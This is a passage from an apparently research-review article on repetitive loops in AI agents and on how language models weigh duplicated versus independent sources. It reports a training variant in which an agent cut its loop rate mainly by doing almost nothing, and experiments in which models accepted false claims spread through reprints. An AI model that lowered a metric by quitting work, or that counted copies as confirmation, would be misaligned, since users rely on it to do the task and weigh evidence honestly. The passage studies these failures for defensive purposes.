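The mildest response to a detected loop is to add a message to the scratchpad. *RADAgent* (Guo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses an open model with 30 billion parameters to process DNA sequencing data in 16 stages. When the agent repeated an identical call, the harness added a message telling it to stop using tools and write the summary required at the end of each stage. The message appeared 14 times and ended the loop in 12 cases. In the other two, the agent continued until it reached the limit of 200 calls.

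Of the 12 stages where the agent stopped repeating itself, eight succeeded and four failed. At one stage of the pipeline, the message ended three loops, but the stage failed each time. Guo and colleagues also replayed the loop with two scripted stand-ins for the model. One repeated a call until it received the message, and the other ignored the message. These tests confirm that the harness delivers the message properly, but they can't show how a real model would respond.

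The message probably worked well here because the model had often finished without recognizing it and only needed to stop. Across 16 runs of the pipeline, Guo and colleagues found six cases in which the model had used all 200 calls on a stage whose output files were already complete. An agent stuck halfway through a task needs a better next action, which a warning can't necessarily supply.

Yang and colleagues tested warnings on harder tasks. They ran three models on 90 software bugs, without help and with four kinds of assistance, for 1,350 runs in total. When the agent received a warning after three identical calls in a row, it stopped repeating itself in 80 of 164 cases. In 60 of those 80, it fell into another series of identical calls later in the same run. The change lasted after only 20 of the 164 warnings, or 12%.

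Short messages did best overall. The table covers all five kinds of problem that ToolPulse reacted to, including repeated calls. A correction counts as useful if the agent did something about the problem, which for repeated calls means that it did not make another series of them.

| Assistance | Alarms followed by a useful correction | Bugs fixed, of 270 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 101 |
| A short reminder of what the agent did | 67.8% | 105 |
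| The reminder with fixed advice | 59.2% | 104 |
| The reminder and the result in a structured format | 52.6% | 99 |
| Advice written by a second model | 56.1% | 103 |

The second column has no figure for agents without help, which makes the other figures hard to interpret. In a smaller pilot study, the agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the same call twice in a row on three occasions without receiving a warning, and it moved on by itself each time. So some of the corrections in the main study would probably have happened without a warning. Whatever effect the warnings had on the agent's behavior, the number of bugs fixed hardly changed.

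Chen and colleagues compared several remedies on Qwen3-8B, with compression turned on and without retraining the model. Apart from the first row, each result comes from a single run through 300 tasks, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

| Remedy | Loop rate | Success rate | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Remind the agent when it is stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 |
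| Have the agent criticize its own work when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 |
| End the run when the agent is stuck | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.1 |
| Choose words with some randomness | 63.3% | 29.3% | 17.0 |
| Penalize words already in the text | 65.7% | 29.0% | 16.9 |

The loop rate is an unfair measure of the reminder, the self-criticism and the early ending, because a run with a single repeat counts as looping and all three remedies act only after the agent repeats something. But with these remedies the agent didn't save many steps or complete more tasks either. In the last two rows, the agent looped in more runs but also succeeded more often. Both settings change every word the model writes, so the extra successes may have nothing to do with loops.

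### Blocking the call

The harness can block a repeated call instead of warning the agent. The blocker that Chen and colleagues tested cut the loop rate to 5.7%, counting only the calls that ran. If blocked calls also count as loops, the rate fell only from 57.3% to 46.7%.

The blocker barely changed how often the agent tried to repeat itself. The agent proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks with the blocker and 69.8% without it. The model still had to write out each repeated call before the harness could refuse it, so the blocker didn't reduce the text per task, which was 24,900 tokens with it and 23,900 without. It does prevent the tool from running again, and that alone can be worthwhile when a search costs money or a repeated call would send the same email twice.

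Results were better when software replaced the repeated action with a different one, as Yu and colleagues did with Jev, the fast model that ranks actions. On the navigation game, actions beyond the allowed number of repeats fell from 5,462 to 42 over 100 tasks. But 38 of the tasks still failed, and Jev's next choice was often no more useful than the action it replaced.

### Handing over to a stronger model

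Yu and colleagues then tested a method called LoopRoute, in which a larger language model takes over when Jev gets stuck. Before each action runs, the software checks whether Jev has already taken it twice in the same observed state. If so, the larger model is given the full record of the run and chooses the next two actions, after which Jev continues.

In the household task where Jev kept examining, opening and closing a microwave, it had put a tomato inside without cooling it first. The software stopped Jev's third attempt to examine the microwave from the same state. The larger model opened the door and took the tomato out. Jev then completed the task by itself at step 34.

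The table gives average success rates with seven larger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

| | Household tasks | Navigation game | Cooking game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 77.6% | 39.0% | 54.0% |
| Jev, with its next choice replacing repeats | 88.8% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Jev, with a larger model taking over | 98.6% | 99.1% | 84.1% |
| The larger model throughout | 98.8% | 99.7% | 94.3% |
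| Average saving from sharing the work | 71% | 31% | 46% |

The last row compares the cost of sharing the work between the two models with the cost of using the larger model for every step. On household tasks, sharing the work did almost as well for less than a third of the price.

On the navigation game, Jev and the larger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, exceeded the repeat limit 282 times, compared with 42 times under simple replacement, but they solved 97 of the 100 tasks. The larger model could work out what remained to be done, which mattered more than avoiding every repeat.

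Loops also seem to be a good signal for when to ask for help. Yu and colleagues compared LoopRoute with a version that called in the larger model at random, for about the same number of actions. LoopRoute solved 99% of the navigation tasks and 86% of the cooking tasks, while the random version solved 74% and 75%. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since the random version returned control after one action instead of two. In a separate test on 60 tasks, waiting for three earlier uses instead of two before asking for help led to more calls to the larger model and fewer successes.

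A loop detector cannot prevent irreversible mistakes, because an agent may not repeat itself until after it has made one. In the cooking game, GPT-6 Astra solved all 100 games when it chose every action, but only 83 when it shared the work with Jev. All 17 failures came after Jev did something irreversible, such as destroying an ingredient the recipe needed.

### Training on the agent's own loops

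DeLoop, a training method from Chen and colleagues, changes the model's tendency to repeat calls by using the agent's own runs as examples of what to do and what to avoid. Blocking repeated calls leaves that tendency unchanged.

The agent first works through a set of training tasks while a detector marks its loops. For each loop, the software looks for the next action in the same run that is neither a loop nor the same call. It then saves a pair of actions, one to avoid and one to prefer:

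$$y^- = a_t, \qquad y^+ = a_r, \qquad r > t$$

Here $y^-$ is the looping action, and $y^+$ is the preferred action, which the agent took at the later step $r$. The software stores both with $x$, the record the agent had when it looped. In the run where the agent counted clusters of servers, $y^-$ is the repeated search from row 3, column 0, and $y^+$ is marking that server as visited, which the agent eventually did.

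A later action can be moved back to an earlier point in the run because the agent only looped again or repeated the same call between the two. It had usually learned little in the meantime, so in most cases the later action would have made sense at the earlier point.

If the run ends before the agent breaks out of the loop, the software saves no pair. Chen and colleagues collected 9,403 pairs this way, without correct answers or a judge, and trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 of them. Of the pairs collected, 82.6% came from runs that failed. A preferred action therefore only gets the agent out of the loop, and may not bring it closer to the right answer.

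They trained the model with direct preference optimization, a standard method for learning from pairs, which minimizes this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the original. Each fraction is above 1 if training has made an action more likely and below 1 if less likely. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$, set to 0.05, scales the difference. The loss falls as the preferred action becomes more likely relative to the looping one.

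The model can learn to favor the preferred action over the looping one by raising the probability of the preferred action or lowering that of the looping one. The training logs suggest that it learned to avoid looping much more than it learned to take a particular alternative. The average log-probability of the looping actions fell from −40.6 to −132.6, while that of the preferred actions also fell, from −44.0 to −51.1.

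| Model | Loop rate before | Loop rate after | Success before | Success after | Steps before | Steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% | 6.1% | 25.1% | 25.9% | 15.0 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% | 12.3% | 45.1% | 52.3% | 15.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% | 12.9% | 37.7% | 44.8% | 13.5 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 19.4% | 17.5 | 5.7 |

The success rate barely changed for Qwen3-8B, but it rose by about seven points for the 14B and 32B models, which recovered most of what they had lost to compression. With the full history and no training, those two models had succeeded in 54.0% and 46.7% of runs, respectively. Adding the blocker to the trained 8B model cut executed loops further, to 1.3% of runs, and the model succeeded in 27.7% of runs in a single evaluation.

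The preferred action and the looping action in each training pair both mattered. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only to imitate the preferred actions, it still looped in 37.7% of runs. When they kept the looping actions but replaced each preferred action with a random one from the same history, it looped in 41.9%.

Reinforcement learning is more direct: the model generates new runs and loses reward for each loop. This reduced the loop rate to 15.0%, with a success rate of 24.7%. It did less well than DeLoop, possibly because the penalty discourages loops without supplying an alternative. The penalty has to apply to individual steps. When the model received a single reward for a whole run, based on whether it had looped, the loop rate fell only to 47.3%.

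### Fewer loops or less work?

A low loop rate can be misleading, because an agent that does almost nothing has little to repeat. Chen and colleagues express this as a limit on how much an agent can do. Let $W$ be the number of working actions it takes after the first compression, leaving out calls that view the task or submit an answer. Let $\delta$ be the smallest chance, given what the agent can see, that such an action is a loop. If the agent averages no more than $\varepsilon$ loops per task, then

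$$\mathbb{E}[W] \leq \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

Each working action has at least a chance $\delta$ of being a loop, so an agent that takes $\mathbb{E}[W]$ working actions on average will average at least $\delta\,\mathbb{E}[W]$ loops. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the agent is allowed an average of half a loop per task, it can average at most five working actions. To do more work without looping more, it has to get better at recognizing what it has already done, which lowers $\delta$.

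Some versions of the training produced agents that mostly gave up. With a higher learning rate, which makes each training update larger, Qwen3-8B looped in only 0.7% of runs, but it averaged just 1.6 steps per task and its success rate fell to 19.3%.

Quitting early doesn't fully explain why the standard version looped less. Among the sixth to tenth steps of runs that got that far, the share of loops fell from 22.3% to 4.1%, and among the next five steps it fell from 32.8% to 7.0%. But shorter runs must account for part of the drop in the overall loop rate, from 57.3% to 6.1%. When Chen and colleagues compared only runs of 11 to 20 steps, the loop rate fell much less, from 69.1% to 29.2%.

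### Does the training work on other tasks?

Results elsewhere are uneven. Chen and colleagues also trained DeLoop-Mix, a version of Qwen3-8B, on 4,635 extra pairs from household and computer terminal tasks. They tested it in several environments. Most of these have their own rules for detecting repeats, so changes within a row mean more than differences between rows.

| Environment | Loop rate before | Loop rate after | Success before | Success after |
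|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGym | 57.3% | 10.1% | 25.1% | 30.3% |
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 55.2% | 27.6% | 37.3% | 38.1% |
| Household tasks in the Open-AgentRL harness | 79.0% | 73.5% | 43.9% | 45.5% |
| Simulated apps (AppWorld) | 73.7% | 40.9% | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Science tasks (ScienceWorld) | 96.5% | 83.5% | 3.5% | 1.5% |

On household tasks, the loop rate halved in one harness and barely moved in the other, even though the tasks were of the same kind and the training data contained nearly equal numbers of pairs from each harness. A developer therefore can't assume that a result will carry over, even when only the software around the model changes. On AppWorld and ScienceWorld, the agent looped less and succeeded slightly less often, though it had rarely succeeded there to begin with.

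Results were much better on web research. On BrowseComp-Plus, DeLoop-Mix cut the loop rate from 22.4% to 1.2% with no loss of accuracy. Training on CodeGym pairs alone lowered it to 6.4%.

The higher success rate on CodeGym probably came more from the extra examples than from fewer loops, since training on those examples alone raised success by a similar amount.

### When a repeat is the right choice

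A ban on repeated calls also stops useful ones, such as checking a build a second time. Under compression, 29.9% of the untrained Qwen3-8B's repeated calls returned something new, so a blocker that answers every repeat with the old result would sometimes give the agent outdated information.

Training also discouraged some useful repeats, though it was more selective than a ban. Loops fell from 24.9% to 2.5% of all steps, while repeated calls that returned new results fell from 10.6% to 5.8%. The trained agent also took far fewer steps, so the number of useful repeats per run fell more sharply, from about 1.6 to 0.3. Shorter runs need fewer checks, so not all of this drop was a loss. But where a retry was reasonable, the trained agent made the call in 36.1% of samples, compared with 51.7% for the original model.

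Warnings can also interfere with a sensible response. In the pilot study by Yang and colleagues, an agent without warnings found that the testing tool pytest was missing and later installed it. An agent that received a message after each failed call first tried to write code that avoided pytest, and installed it only after several more failures. Failed calls are often a normal part of debugging, and a message asking the agent to reconsider may lead it away from the obvious fix.

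A better rule would check whether anything has changed since the last attempt. ToolPulse does this for errors, raising an alarm when a tool fails with the same error as in a recent call and the agent has changed neither the program nor its environment in between. An agent that edits the code and reruns the same test doesn't trigger the alarm, even if the test fails the same way. The judging model accepted 110 of the 154 alarms raised under this rule, and the agent stopped the behavior after 100 of those 110. However, ToolPulse detects only changes the agent makes itself. A second attempt may also succeed because a website has come back online or another program has finished its work.

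OpenDev leaves the hardest cases to the user, who may know that a job is slow and let the agent check once more. When an agent runs unattended, no user is there to decide, so it is safer to limit retries and pause between them than to ban them or allow any number.

### Loops in the surrounding code

Some repetition comes from the harness rather than the model's choice of tool call. A programmer may have written a loop with no reliable way out, so the harness calls the model again and again. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for this fault in 6,549 public Python projects that use agents. Its tool, IAL-Scan, searches code without running it for paths that could keep triggering resource-intensive work. Manual review confirmed 68 of the 74 problems the tool reported. These were in 47 projects, fewer than 1% of the total, but the tool may have missed others.

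One planning program asks a model for a plan and tries to read the reply. If the format is wrong, the program ignores the error and asks again. It has no limit on attempts, so it will keep asking for as long as the model gets the format wrong. When the model in a virtual assistant from NVIDIA returns nothing useful, the code adds a message asking for "a real output" and calls the model again. Each attempt makes the record longer and the next call more expensive.

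| Pattern | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Retrying after an error | 17 |
| Continuing as long as the model requests tools | 16 |
| Agents replying to one another | 14 |
| A workflow that returns to an earlier stage | 9 |
| Other | 12 |

A fingerprint detector could easily miss the NVIDIA case, because the agent may make no tool call. Training the model wouldn't remove the fault, though a model that always replied in the right format would trigger it less often.

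The usual protection is a cap on repetitions, which most agent frameworks provide. Hou and colleagues found that the cap has to cover the path that repeats. Suppose a program allows an agent ten turns, then has a second model grade the answer and restarts the agent if the grade is poor. The cap limits each attempt to ten turns but doesn't limit the number of attempts. A loop that ends only when the model produces a certain output may also run forever, because the model may never produce it.

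Software written to recover from failures can have the same fault. When Guo and colleagues deliberately removed a file that their DNA pipeline needed and left no backup, the harness retried the stage five times. It should have passed the problem to a repair agent but never did, and the run timed out.

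## When does another source add evidence, and can models tell?

An agent can collect the same information twice without looping. If a search returns a page the agent hasn't read, no loop detector will fire, but the page may only repeat an earlier one. In the made-up shipyard run, the trade magazine was new to the agent but shared an evidence root with the newspaper, because both relied on the company's press release.

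### Sources and evidence roots

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, illustrates the difference between sources and evidence roots with two groups of three analysts who all predict that a firm will default. In the first group, one analyst has examined the firm's audited accounts, another has seen payment data from its banks, and the third has interviewed its suppliers. In the second, the analysts make different, detailed arguments, but all three rely on the same credit-rating report. Both groups cast three votes for default, but the second group has no evidence left if the rating is wrong.

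Agents in real use often cite several pages that trace back to the same original source. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) found this in a third of the runs they checked.

Bara measures what a new report adds by comparing it with the reports the agent already has. Let $\Theta$ be the fact in question, $R$ the reports so far and $Z$ the new one. The new report's contribution is

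$$I(\Theta; Z \mid R)$$

This quantity, called conditional mutual information, measures how much $Z$ reduces the uncertainty about $\Theta$ for someone who already knows $R$. It is zero when $Z$ is a verbatim copy of a report in $R$, even if a reputable outlet printed the copy.

Reports with separate origins may not be independent either. Two surveys may sample the same unrepresentative group, and two sensors may pick up the same interference. A record of where each report came from can reveal a shared origin but can't rule out an unrecorded common cause.

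### What several reports are worth

Take a yes-or-no question with even odds at the start, and reports that are each right 65% of the time. One report multiplies the odds of its answer by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. Each further independent report that agrees multiplies them by 1.86 again, so after $n$ of them the probability that the answer is right is

$$P_n = \frac{0.65^n}{0.65^n + 0.35^n}$$

| Reports that agree | Probability if they are independent | Probability if they are copies |
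|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.65 |

An agent that counts three copies as independent reports therefore puts its chance of being wrong at 14%, when it is really 35%.

Most sources fall somewhere between copies and full independence. Suppose $k$ sources each estimate a number, their errors follow a normal distribution with the same variance $v$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The average of the $k$ estimates then has an error variance of

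$$\frac{v\,[1+(k-1)\rho]}{k}$$

The average of $n$ independent estimates would have an error variance of $v/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that the $k$ sources are worth:

$$n = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Four sources at $\rho = 0.5$ are worth $4/2.5 = 1.6$ independent ones. Adding more helps very little, because the equivalent number of independent sources can never exceed $1/\rho$, so even a thousand sources at $\rho = 0.5$ are worth less than two independent ones.

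The correlation $\rho$ is between the sources' errors, not a measure of how often they agree. Two accurate, independent sources will agree most of the time because both are usually right. A second source adds less evidence when one source being wrong makes the other more likely to be wrong too.

### New evidence from an old root

A later report from the same root can still give the agent information relevant to the question. For example, a second article based on the shipyard's press release might mention that the 1,200 people include contractors, a detail the newspaper left out.

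Bara models this by splitting a report's error into two parts. The root has an error of its own, with variance $\sigma^2$, and each reader adds a separate error, with variance $\nu^2$. When $m$ readers make independent mistakes, the error variance of their combined estimate is

$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\nu^2}{m}$$

Adding more readers averages out the reading mistakes but not the error in the root. In this model the correlation $\rho$ equals $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\nu^2)$, the share of a report's error variance that comes from the root.

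Bara tested the model with a small language model from Anthropic's Haiku line. The language model read short memos about fictional companies and combined three figures in each memo to estimate the company's revenue. The memos themselves differed somewhat from the true revenue. Bara then pooled the estimates as if they were independent and calculated a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. With one reading of one memo, the range contained the true revenue for 94.0% of 300 companies. With 32 readings of the same memo, the range contained it for only 26.3%.

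The range contained the true value 92.7% of the time when 16 readings came from 16 separate memos, compared with 40.0% when all 16 came from one memo, so the number of readings alone was not the problem.

Discounting for the shared memo kept this figure at 85.0% or higher, but the range was still too confident. The model tended to misread the same memo in the same way, with a correlation of about 0.72 between its reading errors. Once Bara allowed for this as well, the range was right between 94.0% and 95.3% of the time. Rereading a page, or giving it to several copies of one model, therefore adds much less evidence than giving it to an independent reader.

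### Can an agent recognize a copy from its text?

A model can sometimes tell whether another source adds evidence, but no method that uses only the reports can always do so. Suppose an agent has two identical reports, each with a 65% chance of being right. The probability that they are right is 0.65 if one is a copy of the other and 0.78 if they are independent. The text is the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only the text must give the same answer. The best compromise is about 0.71, which is off by 0.06 either way.

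Similar wording is a useful clue that reports share a source, but it can mislead badly. Bara gave four reports at a time to software that grouped them by the similarity of their explanations. Replacing the explanations with differently worded templates raised the average number of groups by 1.43, while taking the reports from four memos instead of one raised it by only 0.04. The templates were artificial, and Bara presents the experiment as a stress test, so such software may do better on ordinary text.

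In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) used software to search 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-duplicate at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, since the sample contained only about 28% of the full collection and left out the matching articles for many copies. In a labeled sample of 150 matching pairs, 52 were stories from a news agency, 40 came from outlets with the same owner and 22 were syndicated. Only 8 reproduced a press release or statement. Another 27 were false matches, mostly login pages and other standard text.

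The software compared five-word sequences. It recognized 92% of lightly edited reprints, but none of the 600 rewrites by three language models. Metales and colleagues therefore tried a test that measures what percentage of the names, dates, figures and quotations in the later article are missing from the earlier one. If it is below 40%, the test classes the later article as a copy.

This test detected 91% of the rewrites by phi4, a 14-billion-parameter model, and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it detected only 17% of articles that journalists had written from a shared source, because journalists usually add details of their own. Some of those details may be real evidence, so neither "copy" nor "independent report" describes such an article well.

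### Do models discount copies?

Metales and colleagues also asked four language models whether each of 320 claims was true. They varied the number and wording of the supporting reports, and the information the models received about the reports' origin. The clearest results come from 80 false claims about invented people, because the models could not already know anything about these people. Without any report, the models accepted at most 1% of these claims.

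| Evidence shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reprints | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten identical reprints | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three reports in different words | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three reprints, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three reprints, with a table of their origins | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |
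| Three reworded reports, with a note that they are one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

Llama 3.2 and phi4 clearly treated reprints as confirmation. The note on the reprints had no significant effect on either model, but the table of origins helped Llama 3.2. One report was usually enough to sway Gemini 2.5 Flash, so reprints could do little further harm.

Gemini 2.5 Pro responded most to information about origins, but too strongly. It accepted the story alone 64% of the time, and three reprints of that story should be about as convincing. With the note, it accepted none of the false claims and none of the true claims about invented people. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story, though the note was only about the number of sources.

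The number of outlets also affected the two smaller models. When all three reprints came from a single outlet, acceptance fell from 71% to 0% for Llama 3.2 and from 90% to 62% for phi4. Acceptance was lower with ten reprints than with three for both models, and Metales and colleagues could not fully explain why.

Prior knowledge partly protected the models from accepting reprinted false claims. When the claims contradicted well-known facts, three reprints raised acceptance for phi4 and the two Gemini models from 6% or 7% without a report to between 16% and 31%.

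All four models are more than a year old. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models, some of them newer, on fictional disputes with conflicting reports. They repeated a report, then had a second speaker pass on the same observation, and then had that speaker report their own observation. The table shows how far each change shifted the models' choices, in percentage points. A minus sign means the choices moved in the opposite direction.

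| Model | Repeated report | Second speaker, same root | Separate root | Separate roots, combined test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 | 55.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 | 0.4 |

A separate root had the largest effect on all six models, so they respond to the origin of a report as well as to the number of reports. But the effect depends heavily on what else is in the prompt. In the combined test, Zhang and colleagues also varied the sources' track records and the quality of the evidence. GPT-6 Sol's answers then depended almost entirely on track records and hardly at all on whether the roots were separate.

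The model had noticed the shared origin. When asked directly where the reports came from, it answered every question correctly, and the other five models got at least 97% right. Recognizing that two reports share an origin is evidently a different skill from giving them less weight. Because the disputes had no correct answer, the figures don't measure which model weighed the evidence best.

### The model's own opinion

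A model usually has some view of the answer before it reads any source. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) studies how outside evidence changes that view, using twelve models and more than ten million trials. In one example, a calculator gives 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, but the correct answer is 127. The model can accept the result, reject it or work out the sum again.

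They describe the change with a formula. Let $q(y)$ be the probability that the model gives to answer $y$ before the evidence arrives, and $p(y)$ the probability afterward:

$$p(y) \propto q(y)^{w}\, e^{\phi(y)}$$

The term $\phi(y)$ is the boost for the answer given in the evidence, and is zero for all other answers. The exponent $w$ is the weight of the model's earlier view. A perfectly rational reader would have $w = 1$, but on arithmetic problems the models' weights were between 0.20 and 0.65. With a weight of 0.4, a model that favored its own answer by 9 to 1 would favor it by only about 2.4 to 1 before counting the boost. The models also gave their earlier view less weight when a value came from a tool than when the same value came from a user's message, which is worrying for an agent that relies on tools.

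Kawada and Kellis found that repeated evidence added less than the sum of its separate effects. If the formula applies again with each new message, the second message shrinks the boost from the first. At a weight of 0.4, two equal messages give 1.4 times the boost of one, and no number of messages gives more than about 1.7 times. The same would happen if every message came from an independent source, so the shortfall may not come from sensible discounting of copies.

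The models were also more easily persuaded by errors that they were already likely to make. An agent therefore can't treat its own sense that a claim sounds right as a separate check. If it learned a common mistake in training and then finds the same mistake on a web page, its belief and the page may well share a source.

Asking the model to check the claim is not always enough either. On logic puzzles, models adopted 93% to 100% of the proposed answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them.

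### An instruction to count each source once

Instructions can change how a model weighs evidence. When Zhang and colleagues added a general rule for weighing evidence to an organized list of the facts, the effect of a separate root on Qwen3.5-9B rose from 36.2 to 58.2 points. Testing whether such a change is an improvement requires problems with known correct answers.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) built 2,976 such problems for *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. Each has a hidden yes-or-no fact, two independent sources and three reports from each source. In every problem, each report has a 65% chance of being right. The problems differ in $\delta$, the correlation between whether two reports from the same source are right. At $\delta = 0$, reports from the same source make independent mistakes, as if three reporters at one newspaper had each checked the fact on their own. At $\delta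 = 1$, a source's later reports add no evidence to its first.

The table shows how many independent reports each report is worth when all three from one source agree. The values in the last column are calculated from even odds, using only that source.

| $\delta$ | First report | Second report | Third report | Total | Probability after all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.86 |
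| 0.3 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The formula for correlated sources gives similar totals at the middle levels, 1.88 and 1.36. The match isn't exact because the formula assumes numerical estimates with normal errors.

In the prompt, Shao and colleagues told the models how reliable the reports were, how strongly the reports depended on one another and which ones shared a source. The models then estimated the probability of "yes", with and without an instruction to use only each source's earliest report. The researchers scored each answer by its squared distance from the correct probability.

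Following this instruction exactly can put a model's answer far from the correct probability. Suppose that $\delta = 0$, the odds start even and all six reports say "yes". The correct probability is 0.98, but a model that follows the instruction uses only two reports and answers 0.78. If a source's reports disagree and the earliest is the odd one out, the model counts that source as evidence for the answer that most of its reports contradict.

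| Model | Change in error at $\delta = 0$ | Change in error at $\delta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.0440 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.0441 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.0295 | −0.0302 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.0140 | −0.003 |

Without the instruction, Opus and Sol answered within 0.001 of the correct probability in nearly every problem, so they had almost no room to improve. With it, they followed the rule perfectly and got worse wherever the later reports contained real evidence. Their squared error rose by 0.044, which means that answers that had been almost exact were now typically off by about 21 percentage points.

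Haiku overcounted reports from the same source. At $\delta = 1$, it gave three agreeing reports the weight of 2.9 independent ones, when the correct weight was 1. The instruction fixed most of this, but it was harmful when the reports were less dependent. It went from harmful to helpful somewhere between $\delta = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.6$.

Luna had the opposite weakness and tended to stick to the starting probability regardless of the reports. It hardly ever followed the instruction when doing so would have changed its answer, but its estimates at $\delta = 0$ still moved closer to the truth. At the other three levels of $\delta$, its improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

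The instruction also affected two older open models differently. It helped Qwen2.5-32B at every level, while Gemma 3 27B got worse at $\delta = 0$ and better at $\delta = 1$. A developer can't judge the instruction by how closely a model follows it. At $\delta = 0$, the two models that followed it most closely lost the most, and Luna, which followed it least closely of the main four, was the only one of them to gain.

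Shao and colleagues also tried a gentler note. In it, they told the model that a copy adds nothing, that different reports from one source may add something, and that it should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. This note never raised the error of the four main models by more than 0.0002, but it helped less than the strict instruction where that instruction worked best, such as for Haiku at $\delta = 1$.

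*Copies or Sources?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) points to a similar side effect. According to Shao and colleagues, it found that statements about sources can weaken a model's response to distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 on the log-odds scale, even though those documents are not copies. The loss is small, since one report that is right 65% of the time is worth 0.62 on that scale.

### How much should an agent discount?

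The best argument for counting each source once is that copies are easy to make. A single false story can reach an agent through dozens of pages, and anyone who wants to mislead the agent can produce more. Metales and colleagues tested this defense by inserting true and false claims into real news articles. When phi4 received every report, it accepted 67% of the false claims that arrived through ten rewritten copies. When software grouped the copies it detected and kept one report from each group, phi4 accepted 14%. It also accepted fewer true claims, but the drop was only 2.4 percentage points.

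Removing copies hurt Llama 3.2 more, lowering the share of true claims it accepted from 34% to 24%. Repetition had been persuading it of true claims as well as false ones. Removing copies also didn't help when two outlets agreed to tell the same lie without copying each other.

One argument against discounting is that "same source" covers very different situations. A reprint contains no new work, but a second reporter at the same newspaper may have called the shipyard and counted the cars outside. An agent that gives neither any weight will be less certain than it should be and may keep searching for evidence it already has.

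The size of this loss depends partly on the discounting method. Shao and colleagues calculated the average error of three rules, each applied perfectly by a computer program.

| Rule | $\delta = 0$ | $\delta = 0.3$ | $\delta = 0.6$ | $\delta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report as independent | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
| Count only each source's first report | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0 |
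| Give each source one vote, decided by the majority of its reports | 0.0188 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 0 |

Giving each source one vote does better than counting every report at all levels except $\delta = 0$, and is never worse than using only the first report. Much of the harm in the experiment therefore came from discarding reports unread, and less came from limiting each source to one vote. Shao and colleagues did not test the one-vote version as an instruction to a model.

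The two sides have little to argue about with plain reprints, since ignoring them loses no evidence. They disagree about reports that overlap only in part, where an agent on the web lacks the numbers that made Opus and Sol so accurate. When Shao and colleagues withheld those numbers and described the dependence in words, Opus came within 0.001 of the original answer in 319 of 998 problems and Sol in 435, compared with all 998 when they had the numbers. A verbal description doesn't give enough information to match those answers reliably, and web pages rarely include even a description.

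## Do agents gather independent sources, and can they be made to?

An agent that never finds a second independent source has only one source's worth of evidence, however well it weighs what its searches return. Most of the usual rules for widening a search don't guarantee that it will find a second evidence root. The agent's citations then determine which of its sources the user can check.

### Right answers from a single root

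Zhao and colleagues examined 256 trajectories from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, whose answers had all passed an automatic correctness check. In 85 of these trajectories (33.2%), the agent cited several web addresses that traced back to the same original source.

They found these cases with a test of six checks, applied in order. An answer's label is the number of the first check it fails, or 7 if it passes them all.

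| Check | What an answer needs in order to pass | Answers that failed here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Citation | The main claim cites a retrieved document on the same topic | 23 |
| 2. Several sources | At least two cited documents support the claim | 4 |
| 3. Independence | Those documents have at least two evidence roots | 85 |
| 4. Conflict | If the retrieved documents disagree, the answer acknowledges it | 32 |
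| 5. Handling | The answer reports agreement without exaggeration, or states which source takes which side | 25 |
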